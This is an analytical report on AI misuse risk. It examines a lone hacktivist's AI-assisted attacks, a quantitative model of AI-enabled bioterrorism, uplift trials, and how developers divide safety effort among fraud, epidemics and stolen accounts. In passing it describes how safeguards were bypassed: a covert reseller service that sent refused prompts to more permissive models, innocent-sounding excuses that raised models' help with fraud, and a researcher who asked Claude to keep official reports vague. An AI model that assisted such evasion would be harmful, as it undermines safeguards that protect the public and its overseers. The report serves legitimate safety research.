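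Anthropic stresses that one person made the whole platform, and presents the case as proof that AI lets "low-level" hacktivists carry out attacks that once needed a team. The scale of the work supports the claim that AI can replace a team's labour. It is harder to judge whether AI also made up for a lack of skill, because Anthropic does not say what this person could do without it. Someone who builds their own scanning tools and exploits a previously undocumented flaw, even with Claude's help, may not have been a beginner.

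The case passes the tests for acting alone and acting for a cause, but whether it passes the third depends on what counts as harm. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so it falls far below the thresholds in OpenAI's framework or California's law. Yet it exposed far more people than most terrorists hurt, and a list of political opponents with personal details could help someone else find and attack them. Anthropic calls it a mass attack on privacy, which seems right.

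The case is also a small piece of evidence about motive. The hacktivist had access to the internal systems of 14 organisations and could probably have wiped many of them, but Anthropic reports no attempt to destroy the victims' data. The hacktivist did tamper with one victim's backups, apparently to get back in after a repair. The aim was to expose political opponents, which required the data to survive.

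A motivated beginner in biology still has to buy materials, do the physical work and avoid being noticed, while the hacktivist needed only a computer and somebody else's AI account. If the obstacle for such people was a lack of skill and labour, lone political hacking should grow much sooner than lone biological attacks, and AI developers can look for that growth among their own users.

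## Estimating the risk of a biological attack when few people would attempt one

Hardly anyone has tried to cause an epidemic, but a person who succeeded could kill millions. Whether AI makes this a serious danger therefore depends on several very small numbers multiplied by a very large death toll. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates each of these numbers. He considers an attacker who works alone or in a group of at most five and takes no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The attacker makes and releases a known virus, and the result counts as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die within three years.

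This attacker doesn't have to be acting for a cause. Bruce Ivins or someone with a private grudge would qualify, so the model covers more people than the lone ideologues whose attacks are rare. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person.

### Six parameters

The model splits the expected-harm formula into finer steps and multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money to equip a small laboratory;
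2. the share of them who could make the virus if nobody interfered;
3. the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police;
4. the chance that such a person would try in a given year, which means spending at least a month on it;
5. the chance that a release would start an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths in an epidemic.

The first four depend on education.

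| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try if AI could help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

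For all three groups, Righetti uses a 20% chance of an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths.

The number of people is fairly well supported, because it comes from American degree statistics scaled up to the world. The death toll is also decently supported by records of natural epidemics. The evidence for the rest is much thinner. For example, he gets the 20% by multiplying a 40% chance that at least one known virus would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounding up the resulting 16%.

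Experts disagree strongly about how many people could make the virus. Righetti drew partly on a survey by Williams and colleagues (2025) of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Their median answers implied that about 11% of the PhDs and 1% of the graduates would succeed. Twelve experts consulted for a 2024 report had put the figure for highly skilled people at 55% to 75%. Righetti settled on 20% for the PhDs and 1% for the graduates.

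Success also depends on how long people keep going. By his estimate, about a third of those who spend a month on such a project would last three months, and 8% would last a year. The survey's median chance of success for a graduate was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year, so most of the graduates who could succeed today are among the few who would persist for a year. Because so few people would persist that long, an AI model would add many attackers only if it enabled people to finish within three to six months.

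The figures with AI assume that a model has passed two tests. In one, a randomised laboratory trial, the model raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates who complete the whole procedure within three months. In the other, graduates use the model to write attack plans, and the plans average 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

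Righetti based the other changes on his own judgement. He assumes that a model this good would also double the PhDs' chances in the laboratory, and that twice as many people in the other two groups would try once success looked more likely. He does not change the third parameter, because he expects the additional people to be less talented, which would cancel out the model's help with planning.

### The results and the arithmetic behind them

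| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
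| Reviewers' expected deaths | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The expected 14,000 deaths a year is an average. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the remaining year one might kill millions.

Much of the uncertainty in the estimates with and without AI concerns inputs they share, such as how many people would attempt an attack. An error in one of these inputs would push both estimates in the same direction, so the model is more informative about the ratio between them than about either one alone. The overlap between the two ranges, though considerable, is therefore no reason to think that AI might make no difference.

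The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's draft expected AI to add less risk than he did. The specialists estimated that 350,000 people would be capable of an attack with AI's help, about a third of his figure. The reviewers broadly agreed with him on the rest, but this is weak confirmation because they had read his draft before answering. Participants in the larger survey had not read it, and their median estimates were higher, rising from 0.3% to about 2% a year. Righetti suspects this is partly because they also counted laboratory accidents.

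Multiplying the printed parameters gives slightly different results from the ones Righetti reports, and a few values differ between his tables. His summary tables label the third parameter as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his calculations use it as the share who get through. Taken literally, the label would mean that the police stop PhDs more often than beginners, the opposite of what he argues. If we read the third parameter as a success rate, the values above give a 0.16% chance of an epidemic without AI and 1.14% with it, close to his reported results.

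The deaths don't match as well, since 0.16% of 2.5 million is about 4,000, twice the printed figure. The printed results are medians of many simulations, whereas 2.5 million is close to the mean of a lopsided range whose median is about 1 million. A few simulated disasters with very high death tolls raise the mean but hardly move the median.

The mean is more useful than the median for decisions about safeguards, because expected harm is an average. If the results follow the same skewed (lognormal) distribution as most of the inputs, the reported ranges imply means about four times as high as the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

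### Who accounts for the added risk

In the published results, the number of able people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Multiplying each group's parameters separately shows why.

| | PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able people, without AI | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Able people, with AI | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
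| Chance that an able person tries in a given year, without AI | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.81% |
| The same chance, with AI | 1.21% | 3.43% | 1.04% | 5.68% |

Nearly all the people AI adds belong to the two groups without a biology PhD, and each is much less likely to attempt an attack than someone with a PhD. But there are so many of them that PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three quarters without AI to about a fifth with it.

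The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that more people would attempt an attack. If AI made people more capable of an attack without making them more willing to try, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% a year, roughly four times the baseline instead of seven.

Righetti's tests also show that ability and willingness multiply each other's effects. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only the graduates' ability, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only their rate of trying, to one per million. If he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

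He also considers a model that could help identify a virus likely to cause a major epidemic. This raises the yearly chance only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mainly because he assumes that such an epidemic would kill 10 million people on average instead of 2.5 million.

### What the uplift trials measure

Trials with human participants could replace some of these judgements with evidence, but little was available at the end of 2024. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research of the time in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it didn't support the popular concern about AI and biological attacks.

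Four studies have examined whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots to small groups of students and warned of widespread access to dangerous pathogens, but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND (45 participants of varied expertise) and OpenAI (50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates) included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish the number of participants.

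Peppin and colleagues also objected that these studies covered only information and planning. They knew of no experiment on how better information affects the later stages of an attack, and they called for analysis of every stage. Some worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, but their criticism of the evidence was fair in 2024.

Later trials answered part of it.

| Study | Task | Uplift from AI | Parameter it informs |
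|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | plan an attack | not significant | getting past other obstacles |
| OpenAI, 2024 | gather information for an attack | not significant | ability, indirectly |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | written questions and coding | about fourfold accuracy | ability, indirectly |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | laboratory work | not significant | ability |
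| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | write an attack plan | material for radiological weapons only | getting past other obstacles |

Hong and colleagues tested physical work, not just information, and used a proper comparison group. Gupta and colleagues had far more participants than the early planning studies. But no trial in the table follows anyone through every stage of an attack. Righetti's model covers all the stages, but mostly relies on judgement to connect them.

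The laboratory trial comes closest to the one Righetti's model requires. Four people with AI and five without completed the trial's core sequence of tasks. With numbers this small, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. The ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario is just outside that range, so AI models from mid-2025 probably hadn't reached his laboratory threshold. The match isn't exact, because his participants would have three months and $100,000, while Hong's had 156 hours in the laboratory. Newer AI models may do better.

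The fourfold gain on written and coding tasks can't be used directly in the model, because a person can answer a question correctly and still fail in the lab. Using it directly would raise the graduates' chance of making the virus from 1% to 4%.

The results of even a perfect laboratory trial would need some adjustment. Righetti would pay participants for success, and most would presumably stay to the end, but he estimates that only about a third of real attackers would last three months. He still adds the full ten percentage points to the graduates' ability. If only those who lasted three months got that benefit, the graduates' figure would be about 4% instead of 11%, and the chance of an epidemic with AI would be roughly 0.7% a year. These figures may be too low, since a good enough model could help people finish before they lost patience.

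None of these trials measures intent, and a larger trial or a stronger model wouldn't change that.

### Five cases involving working scientists

The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 look quite different from the trials. The people involved were all working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't accuse any of them of intending harm. Four of the five cases had some connection to a state programme or institution.

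One case began when a safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. A military research institute was to carry out the work. The request led Anthropic to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. After the company banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and later changed the service to send more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse.

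In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. The filters limited this work to weak models, and Anthropic judged that those models had given mainly clerical help. A third scientist used a much stronger model to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

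The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Both projects had state support and largely medical aims, but one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague.

These scientists had training, colleagues and laboratories, so a trial with beginners would not reliably show how much a model could help them. Anthropic designed its biological filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and the filter did little to impede the work on toxins.

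The cases don't show that scientists misuse AI more often than beginners do. Anthropic found these people partly because they had evaded its regional restrictions. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to research institutions in adversarial states, which would naturally turn up researchers, and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic also chose to report cases with an unclear purpose, because it regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user whom its filters would probably stop. If a beginner had asked outright how to start an epidemic, the filters might have blocked the request and the company might have left the case out of its report. The report would also omit beginners who used other companies' models.

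A developer also cannot infer much about a scientist's intentions from research that could serve both good and bad ends. If all 150,000 PhDs in Righetti's model used Claude and a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them each year, it would flag 1,500 innocent scientists a year. At his annual rate of 0.3 per million, someone in the same population would seriously try to cause an epidemic about once every 22 years. A flag would therefore be almost no evidence that a particular scientist was planning to carry out an attack alone.

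State programmes differ because the scientists in them may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The five cases are reasonable evidence that state-supported laboratories want advanced AI models for research that someone could misuse. They don't provide a value for any parameter in Righetti's model, which excludes states, and Anthropic doesn't present them as a sign of imminent attacks.

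### How many people would try?

Better trials could narrow the estimates of ability, but the rate of attempts would still rest on judgement. Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, such as mass shootings and attempts to kill American presidents, and gave less weight to his survey because some answers seemed unreasonably high. For PhDs and graduates, the top of his range for the rate of attempts is a hundred times the bottom. The table multiplies or divides everyone's rate by ten and keeps the other parameters fixed.

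| Rate of trying | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without and with AI | Expected deaths a year, without and with AI | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Righetti's | 0.015% and 0.1% | 200 and 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Righetti's | 0.15% and 1.05% | 2,000 and 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Ten times Righetti's | 1.5% and about 10% | 20,000 and 140,000 | 120,000 |

AI multiplies the risk by seven in every row, so that factor holds even if the estimate of how often people attempt an attack is far off. The absolute risk depends heavily on that estimate, ranging from about one epidemic in a thousand years in the top row to about one a decade in the bottom row.

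Even so, 1,200 expected deaths a year would justify a safeguard that imposes little burden. Preventing them would be worth about $10 billion a year at the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses. The case for a more burdensome safeguard, such as one that keeps many legitimate biologists from using a model, depends much more on which row is right.

The historical record is a rough check on the model's rates. The model multiplies ability by willingness, treating the two as unrelated within each group. Its rates then imply that between two and three people in the world start a serious attempt each year even without better AI, and that nearly all of them fail. That would mean more than thirty attempts from 2012 to 2024, but Binder's data contain no attempted biological attack since 2011 with anything other than a toxin. Ten times the model's rate would mean over 300 attempts, which is hard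 to believe unless almost all of the attackers gave up unnoticed. A tenth of it would mean about one attempt every four years, which fits the record more easily.

But public records can be very incomplete. For one poison, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States this century, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so even an accurate rate for the past decade could be wrong for the next.

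Righetti seems to misstate one of his comparisons, the frequency of plots against American presidents. His main text gives it as 32 per 400 million person-years, while his appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, because 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults is about one per 430 million person-years, so the main text's figure is roughly thirty times too high.

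The appendix also estimates that about one in a billion non-experts would attempt an attack each year. The model's rate for graduates is thirty times higher, at 0.03 per million. The slip may not explain the whole difference, since Righetti weighed several comparisons, but it is a reason to test the lower figure.

If the lower rate applies to everyone except the PhDs and still doubles when AI can help, the chance of an epidemic would be about 0.12% a year without AI and 0.28% with it. About three quarters of that increase would come from the assumption that AI makes PhDs twice as likely to succeed, so a developer would learn more about the danger from a trial with trained biologists than from one with beginners.

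Police and intelligence agencies can judge better than AI developers which rate is more accurate, because they know of plots that never became public.

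## Which mismatches would misdirect safety effort

Suppose an AI developer can fund one more safety team and has to assign it to epidemics, fraud or stolen accounts. Because no team can remove a whole danger, the developer needs to know both how large each danger is and how much harm the team would prevent in each area, given the work already under way there.

Safety effort is misallocated if moving some of it would prevent more harm. A developer can check this by comparing the harm one more unit of effort would prevent in a new use with the harm that unit prevents in its present use. The table uses invented figures and converts deaths into money.

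| Threat | Expected harm per year | First team prevents | Second team adds | Third team adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $400 million | $4 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Epidemic | $300 million | $30 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Break-ins through stolen AI accounts | $100 million | $10 million | $8 million | $5 million |

If three teams work on epidemics because an epidemic is the worst single event, they prevent $37 million of harm a year. Moving one team to stolen accounts would prevent $1 million less harm from epidemics but $10 million more from stolen accounts. The best division puts one team on epidemics and two on stolen accounts, and prevents $48 million. Fraud is the most common crime in the example and does the most harm, but it gets no team because fraudsters soon find another model when one refuses them.

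On average, the three epidemic teams each prevent over $12 million, more than the $10 million that a first team on stolen accounts would prevent, but the third epidemic team achieves almost nothing. A developer therefore can't justify its latest spending on a danger by what its work on that danger has achieved overall. A critic also can't prove that effort is misallocated just by pointing out that fraud is more common.

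### The argument for misallocation

The case against current practice has four premises:

1. Developers and public institutes have limited effort to spend on safety.
2. The attackers they imagine steer where that effort goes.
3. Those imagined attackers differ from the ones people have observed.
4. Moving some effort towards the observed attackers would prevent more harm.

Safety effort is limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* set out a programme on criminal misuse in July 2025, when the institute was still looking for someone to lead it, along with one research scientist and one research engineer. The institute has also said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

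But work on one attacker doesn't always come at the expense of work on another. Mai and colleagues found that giving an innocent excuse for a request made every model they tested more helpful with fraud. Fixing this weakness would probably hinder spies too, since the GTG-1002 operators also got help by posing as security testers. The dispute is about specialised work, since a virology trial does nothing about fraud and a virologist can't easily become a fraud investigator.

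Most of the evidence that imagined attackers influence safety effort concerns the choice of topics. Anthropic writes that it develops threat models with outside experts "particularly in high-risk areas" named in its scaling policy. The UK AI Security Institute gives weight to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to those that the most advanced AI makes worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority add subjects such as child sexual exploitation. Assumptions about who the attacker is have their clearest effect within individual tests. For example, Gupta and colleagues turned away biology graduates because the attacker they were modelling wasn't an expert.

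However, much safety work takes place outside these policies. Anthropic investigates cyber misuse even though its scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for breaking any of the company's rules, including the one on which countries may use its models. The number of bans is a poor measure of effort, since an automated rule can close a thousand accounts in a day, while a single espionage case can take an investigator longer than that.

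Figures on money and staff are harder to use. The UK AI Security Institute puts its research grants at more than £15 million, but that total doesn't show how much goes to each risk. The risks that people write down are a rougher indicator. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers list when they publish models on Hugging Face with academic lists and a database of real incidents. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents and 17% of the risks in the academic lists, but only 4% of the risks that developers listed. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents.

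This is weak evidence of neglect by the largest companies. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the descriptions date from July 2024 or earlier, and 96% of the sections on risk were exact copies of others. Listing a risk also takes little effort. The incidents come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than another machine-written phishing email. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also finds misuse and crime particularly prominent in incident records, which gives the incident half of the comparison some independent support.

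### When a mismatch is deliberate

Observed attackers differ from imagined ones. Ransomware affiliates buy access instead of breaking in, governments hire mediocre contractors, and the people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists. A developer can reply that its frontier safety policy is meant for extreme harm, so ordinary criminals don't belong in it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends thresholds with a margin of safety and favors caution where the evidence is thin.

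That is a good answer to someone who complains that a policy leaves out romance fraudsters, but it doesn't justify choosing the wrong attacker for the extreme case. If the person most likely to cause an epidemic has a doctorate in biology, a trial with history students provides no margin of safety, because that would require testing someone more capable than the expected attacker. Raman and colleagues also warn that a narrow focus on advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities can draw attention away from current hazards.

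Past rarity may not last, either. AI is a good reason to worry about the Lucretius problem that Carpenter and colleagues describe. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 performed cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically need ten years of experience. They also outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

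But this objection applies to every disaster that hasn't happened yet, so a developer can't use it to decide how to divide its effort among them. The developer needs numbers for that, even bad ones. Carpenter and colleagues point to a precedent in American insurance, where the government makes insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One exercise described a car bomb with radioactive material in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind. A developer could similarly publish how many people it expects to attempt a given attack each year, and others could then explain why they think the number is wrong.

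Safeguards may also be why attackers are rare. Biological attacks were rare long before chatbots existed, so AI safeguards can't explain most of the historical record. But they might explain why so few people have been caught using a chatbot to plan such an attack. If so, a developer that dropped its filter because it saw few attackers would be removing the safeguard that kept their numbers low.

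One check is what happens when people can get a capable model without those safeguards. In cybercrime, attackers took up cheap open models in autumn 2026, which suggests that safeguards had been holding some of them back. For biology it is too early to tell. Zhang reports that an open model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but Binder's records of attacks end in 2024, before that model was released.

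### Would moving the effort help?

This premise has the least evidence behind it. Other organisations are often better placed than AI developers to fight ordinary crime. A bank can delay a suspicious payment whichever model wrote the message that led to it, and the police can arrest the fraudster. A developer can refuse to write the message, but if the fraudster then turns to an "uncensored" model, the refusal has prevented very little. Banks and police can't reverse an epidemic, so a developer may be right to give epidemics a larger share of its effort than their share of expected harm.

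In fighting ordinary crime, developers have the advantage of seeing the conversations in which a gang plans its work, while a bank sees only the payment. Developers' most useful contribution may therefore be to detect criminal groups and warn others, and refusing individual requests may matter less.

Nobody can calculate very precisely how much would be gained by redirecting safety effort. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that published estimates run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and that this makes it hard for policymakers to allocate resources. If the total is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so is the value of preventing 1% of it. GovAI reviewed 27 estimates, and its work is the source of the $500 billion figure that Anterola and colleagues use. The tenfold range around that figure is much narrower, but it still covers total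 harm, and a developer needs to know how much of that harm its own safeguards could prevent.

A general complaint that developers imagine the wrong attackers is therefore too weak to justify moving effort. Some specific mismatches give better reasons.

| Mismatch | Effort likely to be excessive | Effort likely to be short | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person doing everything, or bought-in skills | cyber tests in which a beginner must complete every step alone | tests of people who can buy or hire what they lack | fairly high for cybercrime, low for biology |
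| Finding software flaws, or fraud, negotiation and laundering | flaw-finding tests used as the main measure of criminal danger | tests and monitoring of how criminals deceive, bargain and move money | moderate |
| State or non-state | sorting attackers by that label | tests of modestly skilled groups with a state's targets and support | low to moderate |
| Biology novices, or trained and state-supported scientists | more written tests with beginners | planning and laboratory trials with trained biologists | moderate for tests, low for safeguards |
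| Registered users, or stolen and resold access | ever stricter identity checks at sign-up | finding stolen keys, resellers and linked accounts | high |

### One person or several suppliers

In a hypothetical trial, twenty beginners with an AI model and twenty without it attempt a five-step intrusion. All forty fail at the first step, getting into the network, so the testers report no uplift. A real criminal would have bought access for a few hundred dollars. If the testers had supplied it, perhaps eight of the people with AI and two of those without would have finished. The same trial can also exaggerate the danger. A model that was very good at the first step but useless afterwards might alarm the testers, but it would save an established affiliate only the price of access.

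The best reason to keep testing people who work alone is that some would-be attackers can't buy what they need, and a model that lets them do the work themselves creates new attackers. A few solo tests are enough to look for that effect, so they needn't be the standard design.

The evidence that attackers buy skills from others comes almost entirely from cybercrime. Some biological attackers had accomplices, but that is different from having a market with published prices, so there is much less reason to change the biological tests.

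### Breaking in or getting paid

Testing whether models can break into networks should continue. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average, with a smaller computing budget than later models had. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Without such tests, developers might have learned of this change only after real attacks.

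Software flaws also matter a great deal to spies and saboteurs, who don't need anyone to pay them, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations at once. But Cl0p's campaigns suggest that skill at finding flaws should not be the main measure of how useful a model is to a criminal.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argued that researchers had put significant effort into capabilities that "failed to manifest as practical threats". That criticism is now out of date for automated break-ins, but it has held up better for new software flaws, because attackers in autumn 2026 mostly exploited known weaknesses.

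It is easier to show that the commercial side of crime gets too little testing. In 2026, Mai and colleagues described what they believed was the first set of long criminal tasks for evaluating AI safety, and even those tasks leave out laundering the proceeds.

Their results also suggest that safeguards may cover technical requests better than less technical ones. When the criminal purpose was stated openly, the identity theft scenario, which had the most technical prompts, averaged 1.17 on a 1-to-6 scale of readiness to use, while impersonating a chief executive averaged 1.62. Both scores reflect mostly refusals, so the difference is small. With an innocent excuse, the identity theft average rose to 1.89.

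Extra effort would probably do more good in measuring how much AI helps with deception and bargaining, and in spotting when one customer is running two hundred "suppliers", than in making models refuse more requests. An honest supplier and a fraudster can send a finance department nearly the same letter, so a model strict enough to refuse the fraudster would annoy many honest suppliers. This case is weaker if ransomware gangs are short of money mainly because victims distrust them, since a better negotiator would do little to reduce that distrust.

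### States and everyone else

A contractor like i-Soon fits neither "state" nor "non-state" well. To account for such groups, testers would give people of modest skill a lot of time, many attempts and some tools, and have them attack targets that an extortionist would ignore.

A developer's extra effort against states is probably wasted on the best-equipped intelligence services, because governments can build their own models, employ specialists and open new accounts after a ban. Protecting the model from theft may be the most useful thing a developer can do about these services. The case that the effort is wasted is less convincing for contractors with thin margins or for students. Even GTG-20006, the suspected Russian intelligence operation, chose to use Claude.

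In a joint analysis cited by Zhang, researchers from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University argue that misuse risk depends on how an attacker's skills, infrastructure and surrounding system of government interact. This describes the known cases better than a split between states and everyone else. But there are only a handful of known cases, the evidence of sponsorship is doubtful in some of them, and Anthropic could report only the groups it caught. It would be rash to move a large share of a safety budget on that basis, but changing the design of a few tests would cost little enough to be worth doing.

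### Beginners and biologists

How to divide safety effort between beginners and trained biologists depends heavily on how many people would try to cause an epidemic, which nobody knows. Righetti's main estimates imply that most of the risk AI adds comes from people without a biology doctorate, while the lower rate in his appendix implies the opposite.

This uncertainty favours keeping safeguards as they are. A filter that stops beginners from getting help with known weapons interferes with relatively little legitimate work, whereas one aimed at biologists would obstruct many honest biologists for each attacker it stopped.

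Testing is different, because a trial doesn't obstruct anyone's research. Beginners have already taken part in several large trials, including one in a real laboratory. The main controlled evidence on people with biology doctorates is still OpenAI's 2024 study, which used a model that is now very old. Developers would therefore probably learn more from the first good trial with trained biologists than from another trial with beginners. The results would be useful whichever of Righetti's rates is right, since both groups matter in his model.

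Recruiting enough biologists is expensive. Zhang suggests a cheaper approximation, in which testers give participants the intermediate answers that the imagined attacker would already know, so that volunteers don't fail at steps where a specialist would need no help. This could work for planning tasks, but it doesn't give participants a specialist's manual skill.

### Paying customers and stolen keys

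Many safeguards assume that a developer knows who is using its model. Anterola and colleagues give a rough idea of how demanding that assumption is. They calculate that, for a model like Mythos Preview, restricting access would keep the extra cyber harm below $1 billion a year only if it cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They stress that the figure is illustrative.

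Suppose a developer's identity checks wrongly admit enough attackers to leave 1% of the original exposure, and stolen or resold accounts leave another 3%, for a total of 4%. Making the identity checks ten times better would reduce the total to 3.1%, whereas halving theft and resale would reduce it to 2.5%. Once identity checks are fairly secure, improving them further achieves little until someone reduces account theft and resale.

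Identity checks are still worth having because they deter amateurs, leave a record for the police, and force other attackers to commit an additional crime that somebody may notice. Companies also have a reason to protect their keys, because they pay for any use of them, but they haven't always noticed thefts quickly.

The recommendation to spend more on detecting stolen and resold access is the safest of the five because it depends little on who the attackers are. Extortionists, a hacktivist and scientists in restricted countries all bypassed normal sign-up. Better detection would hinder all of them, including those whose motives no tester had anticipated.

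How much harm it would prevent is less clear. Anthropic's count of banned accounts doesn't show how many were stolen or resold, and attackers who run open models don't need an account. Anterola and colleagues list the figures an auditor would want, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people, criminals take over accounts, and people get access through somebody else. They add that no oversight body yet has the power to demand such audits for a threshold shared by all companies.

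### Proposed corrections

Testers could state the attacker's motive and budget before a trial begins. Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers by all six attributes in their policies, and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched the description. An outside auditor would check this, and a public registry would record the description before anyone knew the results. Economists already register trials in a similar way. The registry would stop a tester from deciding after a reassuring result that the attacker had been a beginner. The scheme was still a proposal when Zhang finished the paper in June 2026, and it would need to add motive to the six attributes.

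Computing budgets have had more effect on practice. Anterola and colleagues report that performance on the simulated company attack rose by up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Zhang lists output from Kimi K2.5, a capable Chinese model, at $3 per million tokens. At that price, 100 million tokens cost $300, less than the average price of access to a network. Stopping a test at 10 million tokens therefore assumes that a criminal can't spend another $270. According to MLex, the UK AI Security Institute now says that people should always interpret a model's cyber results in light of the computing budget used to produce them.

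Computing is only one of an attacker's costs, and Google DeepMind's proposed measure would also include labour and time. A useful next step would be to report the cost of each successful attack alongside the price a criminal would pay for the same service.

For attackers who work in groups, Zhang recommends tests that last several sessions and divide the work among participants. RAND's 2024 exercise on planning biological attacks used teams, so team tests are practical. A version for extortion might combine an experienced intruder, a confident telephone caller and a small fund for buying simulated services.

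Developers could also look for patterns across accounts, since requests for a translation, a summary of a company's finances and some code might not look suspicious when each comes from a different account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends monitoring groups of AI agents so that developers can detect and shut down coordinated misuse. Anthropic already does some of this, as when it uncovered the covert service for scientists. But a marketing agency with many accounts can produce similar patterns, and if a criminal spreads his requests across several companies' models, each company sees only some of them. The Singapore document therefore also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

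Finally, people who design tests could consult criminologists about questions that testers tend to skip, such as why an offender would abandon a method that works. Dupont and colleagues found no criminology articles among the 1,366 references in the International AI Safety Report, in what appears to be the 2025 edition. Under the theory they use, people adopt a tool sooner if they can try it cheaply and see it succeed for others, so a safeguard that makes a model unreliable for criminals could slow the model's spread among them even if a determined person can bypass it.

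The UK AI Security Institute provides the clearest sign of change. Its 2025 plan included working with government specialists in serious crime and analysing how people use AI. The institute then built its fraud tests around common crimes, with help from police and policy experts. Those experts aren't necessarily criminologists, and police know most about the offenders they catch. Still, evidence about real criminals changed what a major institute tests. It would be stronger evidence of progress if a developer changed a safeguard because of the test results.
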